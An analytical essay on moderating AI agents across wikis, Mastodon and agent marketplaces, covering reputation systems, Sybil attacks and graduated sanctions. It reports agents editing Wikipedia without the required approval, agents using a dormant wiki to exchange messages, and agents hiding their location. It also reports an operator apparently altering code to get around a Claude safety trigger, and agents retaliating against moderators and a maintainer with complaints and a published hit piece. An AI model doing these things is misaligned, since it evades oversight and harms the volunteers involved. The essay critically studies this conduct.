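Even an organisation with its own security team can take a long time to notice agents. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation of activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits the Foundation found were tests in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thought these were potentially malicious attempts to misuse the tool. Nobody had sought the community approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

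Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Other agents used the tool to take notes about their tasks, but the Foundation found no evidence that agents coordinated through its systems or that anyone gained access to its data. The agents sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

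*OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) dates the outage to May 13, 145 days before the Foundation published its findings. The outage was obvious at once, but it didn't reveal whose agents might have been involved. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said her team started investigating after reading reports of similar activity elsewhere (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Without those outside reports, the Foundation might have taken even longer.

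The attribution to OpenAI remains the Foundation's judgment. Januschewsky cites a Reuters report in which OpenAI thanked the Foundation for its findings and said the two were analysing the activity together, but did not confirm that the agents were its own. Januschewsky also cites The Verge, which reported that OpenAI had been unable to verify that its bots contributed to the outage.

People sometimes find an agent's operator by asking around. Gizmodo reports that volunteers who had banned another AI agent from Wikipedia tried to find out who ran it. Its operator, Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction and objected to the search. He later told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Even with the operator identified, it was hard to tell which of the agent's actions had been his idea.

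The Foundation's statement stressed how much effort it takes to investigate such activity. It warned that many other websites may lack the staff or money to do the same (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The Foundation wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for nonprofit website owners to identify. Monitoring can be expensive for companies too. OpenAI said that reviewing 50 petabytes of its own records for unintended agent activity was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. But OpenAI could search its agents' records directly, while the Foundation had to infer who was behind the traffic reaching its servers.

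### What a smaller community could have found

The problem was much more visible on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there in about two months, using its pages to exchange messages. That is roughly 250 edits a day on a site where almost nobody else was writing. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

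The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the wider pattern became public only in September, when a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective published a report. Moderators can recognise and delete an unwanted page without knowing who wrote it or whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. A dormant wiki also has few regular readers to notice strange pages, and checking 250 edits a day at one minute each would take a volunteer more than four hours.

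Other owners had far less to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, or two or three a week, on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. The teacher might have found the edits by checking the wiki's recent changes once a week, but would have seen only a few unfamiliar accounts leaving links. People recognised the edits as part of something larger only by comparing several websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteer researchers who kept finding more affected sites after the first report.

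## Reputation when reviewers can be manufactured

The volunteers who traced agents' edits from one website to the next pooled what each had noticed. A reputation system does this routinely, gathering reports of how participants have behaved and turning them into a score or a decision about whom to trust.

### Punishment by strangers

Suppose a buyer pays an agent for a translation and receives gibberish. She leaves a bad rating, which takes seconds because she has already read the translation. Later buyers see the rating and punish the agent by going elsewhere, so no administrator has to monitor or punish it.

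Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, compares shared records with private memory, using the same payoffs as Friedman and Resnick. A player who cheats gains 1 point immediately. In a group of 1,000 where players remember only their own encounters, the cheater later loses a point only when they meet the same victim again, about once in 999 rounds. Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless players expect to stay for nearly a thousand more rounds. If everyone can see the record, the cheater loses a point in every later round, so expecting to stay for one more round is enough to deter cheating.

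Even real reviewers give imperfect feedback. Prost notes that feedback on eBay was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, and that fear of retaliation biases public ratings. But a shared record of someone's reputation is useless if that person can write the reviews.

### Copying the whole network

*Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) describes a network's ratings as a trust graph, in which each account is a point and each rating is an arrow with a number attached. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows and treats every account alike, as average stars and follower counts do. A rule is sybilproof if nobody can catch up with a better-rated account by creating more accounts.

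In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof. Suppose a network has 500 accounts, Rosa has the highest score and Max has a low one. The proof takes four steps:

1. Max creates 500 new accounts and makes them rate each other exactly as the original 500 did.
2. The network now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them.
3. A symmetric rule has no way to tell the halves apart, so it must give each copy the same score as its original.
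4. Max owns the copy of Rosa's account, so he now has an account that ties for first place.

Max didn't have to deceive any honest members. According to Loiseau, the theorem still holds if an attacker may add only one account. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar argument about shares of the total score. At least one of the two halves must receive at least half of it, and that half could be the attacker's.

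The theorem leaves out the cost of the attack. If each account cost $3, Max would have to spend $1,500. The theorem also applies only to rules based solely on ratings, so a server that checks personhood credentials could stop him at the first step. But on a network with free accounts and public ratings, a short program could do the copying.

### Starting from someone you trust

Max can copy every account on the network, but he can't make Rosa trust the copies. If Rosa's software calculates scores by following links of trust outward from her own account, it never reaches the copies. The rule is no longer symmetric, because it starts from one account, and the scores differ from reader to reader.

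PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, ranks each page by how often someone would land on it if they clicked links at random and occasionally jumped to a random page. Suppose there are 1,000 real pages and an attacker adds 9,000 that link only to each other. Nine out of ten jumps then land on the attacker's pages, which end up with 90 percent of the total rank. If every jump instead returns to one trusted page, the attacker's pages get no rank until an honest page links to them.

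Maximum flow makes this idea more exact. It treats trust like water in pipes, and an account's score is the most that can reach it from the starting point. Suppose Ana is the starting point, and the links between her acquaintances have these limits:

| Link | Most trust it can carry |
|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | 10 |
| Ana to Chloe | 6 |
| Ben to Dev | 5 |
| Chloe to Dev | 4 |
| Ben to Max | 2 |
| Chloe to Max | 1 |

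Dev can receive 5 units through Ben and 4 through Chloe, so his score is 9. Max's score is 2 + 1 = 3. Now Max invents a thousand accounts and gives them enormous links to each other. Every route from Ana to any of them still has to use Ben's link to Max or Chloe's, and those two links carry 3 units between them. However many accounts Max adds,

trust reaching all of Max's accounts ≤ total capacity of honest people's links to them = 3

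This limit applies to the thousand accounts combined. If Ana's software calculates each score separately, each account can score 3, because every calculation uses the same two links again. A poll that counted everyone with a score of at least 3 would then give Max a thousand votes. To prevent this, the software has to make the accounts share the 3 units, for example by sending trust to all the voters at once.

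Under maximum flow, Max can also climb in the rankings without raising his own score. Suppose Eve gets 3 units through Max and 1 through Dev. She outranks Max until he removes his link to her, which reduces her score to 1. Loiseau gives PathRank as a rule that also prevents this. It ranks accounts by their shortest path from the starting point. Anyone closer to Ana than Max is has a shortest path that avoids him, so he can't cut it. But PathRank doesn't count how many people trust someone, which is much of what a reader would want to know.

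### When agents make friends

This protection depends on honest people having few links to the attacker. If one of Max's agents befriends Dev, and Dev gives it a link of 9, Max's accounts can receive 2 + 1 + 9 = 12 units. They can never receive more than 16, the total Ana hands out, but with 16 they would have as much of her trust as anyone could.

Suppose Max pays someone $5 an hour to chat with people for an hour a day over 90 days, and that person persuades 20 people to add a link. Each link costs Max $22.50. An agent with the average running costs on iLands, about 23 cents a day, would cost about $21 over the same period, or about $1 per link if it also persuaded 20 people. The reputation calculation still limits what Max gets from each link, but he can now afford about twenty times as many links for the same money.

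A network can respond by reducing how much trust one link carries, but honest newcomers then need more links to reach the same score.

SybilGuard and a later method, SybilRank, also rely on fake accounts having few links to honest members, so they too work less well if agents form many such links. Prost points out that they also assume honest members are well connected to each other. An honest group with few outside links, such as a server for speakers of a minority language, may therefore look like a cluster of fake accounts.

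### Following as a form of trust on Nostr

Nostr, which has no sign-up, needs such methods more than most networks. An account's follow list is normally public and signed, so a client can build a web of trust from these lists without permission. Some clients use this web to hide replies from strangers, and some relays accept posts only from accounts within a few steps of the relay's owner.

Suppose a reader follows 200 accounts, each of which follows 200 others. A client that shows replies from everyone within two steps lets in up to 40,000 accounts. A thousand fake accounts followed only by each other stay hidden. But if each of the reader's 200 contacts carelessly follows one fake account, up to 200 fakes get in. The client could show only accounts that at least three contacts follow. That would keep out most of the fakes, but also many real people who had just joined.

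A follow is also ambiguous. People follow parody accounts, news bots and politicians they dislike, so a method that counts every follow as trust will sometimes recommend accounts the reader's friends can't stand.

### The reviews on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on blockchains, also lets them collect public reviews. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can review it, even without having used it, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues examined more than 150,000 reviews on three blockchains. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

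Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be the same party by tracing where each wallet got its first money. A new wallet needs currency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it some. If wallet A funded B and B funded C, the method puts any reviewers among the three in one group. It also links groups across blockchains, and it ignores first payments from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

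| Blockchain | Rated agents | Reviewers flagged | Reviews flagged | Agents with no reviews left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so about 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all of its reviews.

A shared source of money is evidence of manufactured reviewers, but not proof. Exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets, so two strangers who bought currency from the same exchange could share a first funder. A service that automatically tests whether thousands of agents are online might also use many wallets without intending to deceive anyone. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points among agents that had other reviews. That doesn't look like self-promotion, although rivals could have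 been responsible. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points. The method would miss an attacker who funded each wallet separately.

Forging a reputation takes very little skill because the registry's own summary is a plain average. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, one review with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting reviews to a maximum of 100 helps only a little. Raising the average to τ then takes

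n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect reviews, rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. On Base, where a review costs 0.27 cents, that comes to about a cent. The median agent needed only one. Where Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to agents on Base, the median agent had received 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a false review.

They recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and grouping reviewers by who funded them. A median would stop one absurd value from deciding the result, but agents on Base had only 4.3 reviews each on average, so five false ones could still outnumber the rest and set the median. They also recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task. Payment alone is weak evidence, since an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

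### Payments to services that a buyer already uses

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer trust from payments instead of reviews. They work for Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these transactions. Their data cover 66 million payments between March 23 and August 26, 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

Suppose Ana's agent has paid a weather service and is looking for a map service. A method by Ramji and colleagues finds other customers of the weather service and looks at which map services they pay. An attacker can invent customers for a fake map service and keep the money they pay it. But those customers count only if they have also paid the weather service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. The method adapts an idea from Bazaar, in which Post, Shah and Mislove applied maximum flow to past sales in online marketplaces.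 Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at services the buyer already uses can't raise the fake service's rating above m, no matter how many customers the attacker invents.

Ramji and colleagues tested several methods on 813 buyers who later paid a service they had never used before. The next table shows how often each method ranked that service first and how much an attacker would have to spend to promote a fake service to all 813 buyers. A "similar customer" is one who has paid a service that the buyer also uses. The amplified version counts the buyer's own past spending again for each similar customer.

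| Method | Right first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by similar customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as counting similar customers, but taking first place by cheating would have cost 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, was 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent. For the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, the share was only about 2 percent, because an attacker could have taken first place in that buyer's list for $291.

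The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. An attacker could get around this by running a cheap, good weather service for a few months to attract real buyers, then having invented customers pay it. The attacker would get that money back, minus the fees.

The test also measured popularity more than quality. A method succeeded if it predicted what the buyer would pay for next, whether or not the buyer was happy with it. Half of all buyer-service pairs in the data had only one payment, which could easily mean the buyer was disappointed. The 813 buyers were also an unusually active group out of 136,646, most of whom made no further payment in the following month.

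### Trust that payments use up

*AgentValve* describes a protocol that limits how much money an agent can risk on a stranger. It allows a payment only if links of trust between the buyer and the seller have enough free capacity, then reserves that capacity until the buyer reports back. A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while a bad report destroys the reserved capacity. Since no one else can use capacity while it is reserved, a thousand fake sellers have to share what one could have used. In simulations with 10,000 fake sellers, the amount that honest buyers could lose didn't rise, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of fakes when reputation was a simple count of good reviews or sales.

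Trust starts from a set of accounts that the protocol assumes are honest. A new seller can buy a first link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A seller who pays $20 to be trusted with $20 therefore gains nothing by stealing it once.

But the limit applies only to what buyers can lose at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If a buyer fails to report a fraud before the deadline, the protocol frees the capacity as if there had been no fraud. A seller who cheated buyers of $20 every week, unreported, would take $1,040 in a year. A seller can also earn good reports for months to build up links before cheating.

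Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest members along the route by filing bad reports. If routes can have up to ten links, each dollar the attacker pays can wipe out as much as $9 of that trust. Shorter routes limit this, but they also block honest payments. On a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions in 2026, a limit of two links and one route per payment let through only 13 of 100 sample payments, none larger than about $12. Looser limits let through 50. Another 44 would have failed under any limits because the accounts didn't trust each other enough. A simulated network with more links carried almost all payments, so the method may become more useful as a market grows.

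The checks are expensive for small purchases. On Ethereum, approving a payment over a single direct link costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

### Newcomers and early members

An honest newcomer with no links has the same place in the trust graph as any agent with no links, so a rule based only on the graph can't accept one without accepting the other. Friedman and Resnick found that free identities force a community to distrust its newcomers, and flow-based trust applies that distrust automatically. New buyers and new services have the same problem with payments, since Ramji and colleagues' method can't recommend anything to a buyer with no past purchases.

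*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes an inherent trade-off in decentralised reputation systems between serving many purposes, doing without trusted parties and resisting Sybil attacks. Prost found a related trade-off in simulations of a system that judges each author by their weakest signal. Fake accounts lost rank, but honest authors' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely.

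The choice of starting point also affects scores. In the version of PageRank that always returns to one trusted page, that page keeps at least a fixed share of the total rank, however few others link to it, and the pages near it also benefit. If the share is 15 percent and a whole network starts from its founder's account, the founder always keeps at least 15 percent. Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this advantage by calculating scores from several distant starting points and giving each account its lowest score. With a small number of starting points, this method resists spam nearly as well as using one, but someone still has to choose them.

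Early members can also keep their lead without trying. People usually add links to accounts they have seen, and clients that sort replies by trust show the best-connected accounts first. A client could reserve some slots for strangers, but agents would take most of them. Suppose a post attracts 50 replies from established members, 50 from human newcomers and 900 from agents that nobody trusts. If the client shows 45 replies from established members and 5 picked at random from the other two groups, readers will see a reply from a human newcomer on only about one such post in four.

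## Sanctions and what they need in order to deter

A client that hides replies from untrusted accounts takes away an agent's audience but leaves its account open. An administrator can also warn the account, limit who sees its posts or suspend it. The villages Ostrom studied relied on similar penalties, but the offenders were neighbours who would still be there the next season.

### Why the first penalty is mild

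In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes Japanese villages whose guards could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules for shared land. She explains that it makes sense to start with a small penalty because someone who cheats once may have had a bad year, and a heavy fine could leave them resentful and less willing to follow the rules afterwards. A small penalty still shows offenders that they were noticed, and it reassures the other users, most of whom are willing to follow the rules as long as they believe that others do.

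A mild first penalty deters only if three conditions hold. The offender must keep the same identity, or nobody will know they have offended before. They must have something to lose, because a mild penalty deters through the threat of heavier ones. And they must be able to learn from the penalty.

Open networks also use sanctions that increase in severity. Mastodon moderators can send a warning, hide an account's posts from people who don't follow it, or suspend it. Wikipedia's volunteers use standard warnings with four levels, from one that assumes good faith to one that threatens a block. But a warning may have no effect on an agent. As Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation*, many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may have no record of a penalty it received the day before.

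### When a penalty deters

Suppose an operator gains g from one violation, and moderators detect it and close the account with probability p. The operator can then do without the account, losing its value V, or replace it at a cost of C. They will choose whichever is cheaper, so the penalty deters if

p × min(V, C) > g

Suppose posting a scam link earns $0.50 and moderators catch 30 percent of such posts, closing the account each time. If a new account costs $0.01, the expected loss per post is 0.3 cents, which is too little to deter anyone. Even if moderators caught every link, the loss would be only one cent. If a new account costs $5 and the old one was worth at least that much, the expected loss is $1.50, three times the gain. The expected loss equals the gain when a new account costs about $1.67, which is also what an account earns on average before moderators close it.

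Warnings raise the price that accounts must reach before spamming stops being profitable. If moderators close an account only at the third detection, it posts ten links on average and earns $5, enough to buy a replacement. If they give four warnings first, it earns $8.33, so spamming is profitable even when accounts cost $5. Mild first penalties give well-meaning people time to learn, but they also let everyone else break the rules several times before losing an account. Wikipedia's volunteers can skip warning levels in blatant cases.

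C can be much higher than the price of signing up, because a new account doesn't replace two years of friendships or good reviews. V can be lower than C. A spammer who expects to earn $1 more from an account loses only $1 when it closes, even if a new one costs $5.

The condition assumes that somebody weighs gains against losses, so it doesn't apply to an agent that breaks rules because of a software fault and whose operator isn't paying attention. For such cases, Johnson distinguishes deterrence from containment, which limits the damage an agent can do whether or not anyone learns from the penalty. An agent that posts 360 times an hour and breaks a rule in every tenth post commits 36 violations an hour. If the server limits it to ten posts a day, it commits one violation a day. But the operator can get around the limit by opening more accounts, so containment also works poorly when accounts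 are free.

Administrators can also direct a penalty at someone other than the account holder. The next table applies the three conditions to four possible targets.

| Target | Does its identity last? | What can it lose? | Can it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Only if replacing it is costly | Followers and a good record | Only if the operator's software stores the penalty |
| Server | Yes, if it has a real community | Its members' connections to other servers | Yes, if its administrator hears the reason |
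| Operator | Yes, but often nobody knows who it is | Money, reputation and all their agents | Yes |
| Model provider | Yes | Customers and reputation | Yes, but it may know nothing about the violation |

### Suspending an account

The agent that toot.wales suspended in September 2026 appealed and also emailed the help line, according to jaz (2026), so the volunteers had two messages to deal with.

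The effort of writing an appeal discourages people from making hopeless ones, but it doesn't discourage agents. If 50 suspended agents appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes to settle, a moderator needs 8 hours and 20 minutes. Abolishing appeals would save that time, but people whom moderators suspend by mistake would have no way to contest it. Limiting each account to one short appeal might be a reasonable compromise.

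Wikipedia's volunteers had a longer argument with TomWikiAssist, an agent that ran on Claude and OpenClaw and wrote articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that on March 6, 2026, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated, and the agent then disclosed that it was an AI. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

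Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked the agent its purpose. The agent answered at length and named its operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent then wrote a complaint accusing that editor of incivility and harassment, and asked someone else to file it because the block prevented the agent from doing so. Wikipedia's administrators removed the agent's access to its own talk page. Gizmodo reports that the agent then published complaints on a blog and warned other agents about the string on Moltbook.

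TomWikiAssist's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026) calls the block fair and objects mainly to the questions about who ran the agent. It also says that Wikipedia's talk pages and appeals presuppose someone "who persists across sessions". The editor the agent had accused later searched its public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string, apparently to get around it.

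Blocking TomWikiAssist was easy. Editors spent far more time on the questions, the complaint and the search through the code, and The Wikipedian judged that the agent had caused much more drama than damage. A mild first penalty is supposed to encourage conversation, but with TomWikiAssist the conversation took the most time. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and hid its location by routing its traffic through home internet connections. It didn't argue when an administrator blocked it.

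### Cutting off a server

An administrator can block a single account on another server, but only that server's administrator can warn or close the account. If that administrator does nothing, the last resort is to defederate the whole server.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 such blocks on Mastodon and Pleroma, a similar program. They chose accounts on either server that had replied to someone on the other in the 13 weeks before the block, and matched each with a similar account unaffected by the blocks. This left 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. The study is quasi-experimental. Administrators did not choose servers at random, but the matched accounts show roughly what would have happened without the blocks.

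In the 13 weeks after a block, accounts on the blocked servers made a median of 135.5 fewer posts than in the 13 weeks before, compared with a drop of 18 among their matched accounts. Accounts on the blocking servers made 54.5 fewer posts, almost the same as the drop of 53.5 among their matches. In the statistical model, a typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. Colglazier and colleagues also used software to score how rude or disrespectful each post was, and found no detectable change on either the blocked or the blocking servers.

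Defederation therefore reduced activity on the blocked servers without measurably reducing activity on the blocking servers, but it didn't improve anyone's behaviour. One likely reason is that Mastodon doesn't tell the members of a blocked server what has happened or why. They just lose some followers. Many of the users in the study had probably done nothing wrong, so they had no bad behaviour to correct, and the drop in their posting was a harm.

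The sample leaves out some of the cases that matter most for graduated sanctions. Colglazier and colleagues excluded 1,347 blocks that stayed on the public record for less than 92 days, and some of these may have ended because the two servers settled their dispute. They also excluded accounts affected by blocks on more than one day, so the results don't show what happens when many servers cut off the same server over several weeks.

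A server with a few hundred human members meets all three conditions reasonably well, as long as someone tells its administrator what went wrong. A server that an operator sets up for a thousand agents may have nothing to lose but a domain name, which costs about $10 a year. If each agent earns 50 cents before other administrators react, the operator makes $500. Defederation contains the harm well because it removes all thousand accounts at once, but it will hardly deter the operator from buying another domain.

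### Shared blocklists

A block by one small server has little effect on an offender, but the penalty grows when hundreds of administrators use the same list. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Of these, 364 published the list of servers they blocked, and 169 of those, about 9 percent of all the servers, also gave reasons. Spam was a reason on 70 percent of the lists with reasons, and automated bots on 47 percent.

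Some widely used blocklists combine the judgments of many administrators. Seirdy's Tier-0, for example, includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists. Requiring this much agreement probably prevents some mistakes, but the sources are secret, so the administrator of a listed server may not be able to find out whom to ask for another chance.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators, who disagreed about how severe sanctions should be. One thought a mistaken block only cut contact temporarily, because the blocked side could get in touch. Another didn't want to apply someone else's moral judgment to an entire community. A third mainly blocked servers whose administrators ignored complaints or were the problem themselves, which is close to Ostrom's principle of starting with mild sanctions.

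One moderator advised beginners to do the reverse: start with too many blocks and relax them later, because "burnout is real". That makes some sense when new offenders take less effort to create than to warn, but it also blocks innocent servers.

Large servers are also harder to punish. Two moderators wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought it was poorly moderated, but that would have cut their members off from a huge number of people. The study did not test whether servers improve after appearing on a list, so we still lack evidence that shared lists deter anyone.

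### When the offender strikes back

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. He explained, in an account excerpted by jmason.ie (2026), that low-quality contributions had been straining the project's reviewers. The project therefore required a person to take part in any new code and show that they understood it.

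The agent's account had offered a small speed improvement for a task labelled suitable for newcomers. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, from The Decoder, reports that he called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and claimed that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. The agent had its own accounts, so he would have lost very little if they had been closed, whereas Shambaugh writes under his own name.

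Even rare retaliation can greatly increase the time it takes to enforce a norm. Suppose a maintainer takes two minutes to reject an agent's code, and one rejection in 200 leads to eight hours of dealing with a public attack. The attacks add an average of 2.4 minutes to each rejection, more than doubling the time it takes. Some maintainers might accept doubtful code to avoid the risk. Nobody seems to know how often agents actually retaliate. In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

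All three conditions hold for the operator, who can lose money or reputation and can rewrite an agent's instructions. But administrators can penalize an operator only if they know who it is, which depends on credentials or registers that most open networks lack. Even a name may not be enough. When TomWikiAssist named its operator, editors couldn't tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia forbids revealing editors' identities. The operator later confirmed his role to journalists.

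### Complaining to the supplier

The company that supplies an agent can be easier to find. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, and a writer at Tedium received half a dozen in two days. After Sebo posted about the emails on X, iLands founder Tang apologised and said the company had found no central instruction behind them.

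iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed can stop either one agent's emails or all of them. Tang said the company was also reviewing limits on how often agents could write, ways to keep several agents from contacting the same person, and controls to stop contact. He didn't promise to introduce any of these.

Sebo could not have solved the problem by complaining to the agents individually, because iLands had more than 27,000 of them and each could have emailed him once before stopping. The company could change the rules for all its agents at once, and it had a reputation to protect. But the change took public complaints from journalists and a professor, and somebody without an audience might have waited longer. The unsubscribe link also leaves the work to recipients, who would have to unsubscribe separately from every similar company.

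One of the emails suggests that an agent with something to lose may pay attention to rules. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Yun, an iLands agent, which said it had not pitched to a publication that barred AI-written submissions. Every action used up some of Yun's token budget, so a hopeless pitch would have wasted tokens. This is weak evidence, since it comes from an email asking for money. Yun also gave its shrinking budget as the reason it was looking for work.

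Companies that supply the underlying language models are further from the offence. The string that editors posted on Wikipedia worked a little like a sanction at this level, because it relied on a feature of Claude and editors didn't need to know who the operator was. But it could also have interrupted a harmless assistant reading the page for somebody, and an operator could filter the string out.

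A model provider can also close a customer's account. This wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because its operator switched between several models, which came from multiple providers according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of one of Shambaugh's later posts. Some models are free to download, so no provider can cut off their users. Providers could reasonably act on harassment or fraud, but they are unlikely to know or care that a small server expects content warnings on film plots.

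### Penalties that an agent can look up

A server could make up for an agent's poor memory by keeping the record itself. In Johnson's design for a knowledge base that agents write and review, penalties rise from warnings to limits on activity, loss of privileges and finally a ban. Serious violations count for more. An agent or its operator can look up the rules and the agent's current standing in machine-readable form. At the start of a task, an agent might learn that it had two warnings and could post only ten times that day.

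At the higher levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and restart it. The design also treats faults differently from attacks. An agent that makes random errors goes into temporary quarantine, where its votes count for less but its errors don't bring it closer to a ban. Errors that consistently favour bad articles suggest bad intent. An attacker might add random errors to get the milder treatment.

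Johnson tested the wider design in a simulation with 100 agents that followed simple programmed behaviours and did not use language models. Johnson ran the simulation 30 times under each of two sets of conditions, with 500 rounds per run. No agent broke enough rules to trigger the first penalty, so removing the penalties changed nothing. Johnson suggests that the system may already have reduced the influence of badly behaved agents by giving their votes less weight, or that the penalty thresholds were too lenient.

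The results also include false sanction rates of 3.3 and 6.8 percent for honest or merely faulty agents. These rates contradict the statement that no penalty was ever triggered, and they are the same when penalties are switched off, so they can't be used to estimate how often the system would punish the wrong agent.

A better test would put the same posting limits on real agents on a working server, but let only some of them look up why they were limited. If those agents broke fewer rules than the others after the limits ended, the explanations would probably be the reason. Such a test would still cover only one server, and an agent banned from one Mastodon server can start with a clean record on another.

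### The incentive to hide

Penalties for operators may fall mainly on the honest ones. ForkLog quotes the administrator who blocked TomWikiAssist as saying that Wikipedia was lucky the agent disclosed that it was an AI, because other agents have a reason to hide if disclosure leads to a ban. Editors found TomWikiAssist's operator through that disclosure. The Wikipedian names no operator for HermeneuticMind.

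The deterrence condition shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a server can trace every violation by a declared agent to its operator and charges a penalty of F, but detects only a share p of violations by undeclared agents. The most it can take from an undeclared agent's operator is the account, which costs C to replace. An operator who expects to break a rule occasionally is better off declaring the agent only if

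F < p × C

With 30 percent detection, F must be below $1.50 if accounts cost $5, and below 0.3 cents if they cost a cent. Cheap accounts therefore limit how severely a server can treat even the operators it knows.

One response is to reward operators for declaring their agents, for example with a higher posting limit or Johnson's option to repair an agent and carry on. If declaring an agent is worth $1 to an operator for every violation they expect to commit, the server can raise F by $1 without giving them a reason to hide it.

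Communities can also punish agents for their conduct rather than for being agents. A server that suspends every declared agent gives operators no reason to declare one, whereas Wikipedia lets operators apply for approval, though TomWikiAssist's operator hadn't done so. This approach doesn't help a community that wants only human members, such as a support group, because any agent breaks its main rule by being there.

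A server could also reserve warnings for people and declared agents, and suspend undeclared agents as soon as it detects them. Operators who declared their agents would then have time to correct mistakes. But moderators would sometimes suspend a person they mistook for an undeclared agent, so the server would still need an appeal process and someone with time to read the appeals.

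## Who makes the rules across thousands of servers

An agent banned from one Mastodon server can start again on another, so a rule against spam works much better when many servers share it. A custom such as putting film plots behind a content warning can differ between servers with little trouble. A network therefore needs a way to decide which rules servers should share, which ones each server should set for itself, and who has a say in each.

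### Side canals and main canals

Nested governance divides rule-making between levels. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* gives the example of irrigation canals. Farmers on a small side canal have to agree whose turn comes next, while all the groups along the larger canal that feeds it have to agree how much water each side canal gets. Rules at only one level are not enough, because a fair rota on a side canal doesn't help if farmers upstream have already taken the water.

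Open networks have similar levels. Users choose what to hide from their own timelines. Administrators decide who may join their servers and what members may post, and groups of administrators can share denylists. Software developers set limits for everyone who installs their software. Mastodon's developers, for example, decided to deprecate the sign-up interface that attackers had used.

A little evidence suggests that dividing authority helps online communities. One study in Mindel's dissertation found that polycentric governance, in which several centres share authority, helped communities clear up "information pollution" sooner. But that work dates from 2018, before AI agents, and a community can remove bad content quickly without preserving its norms.

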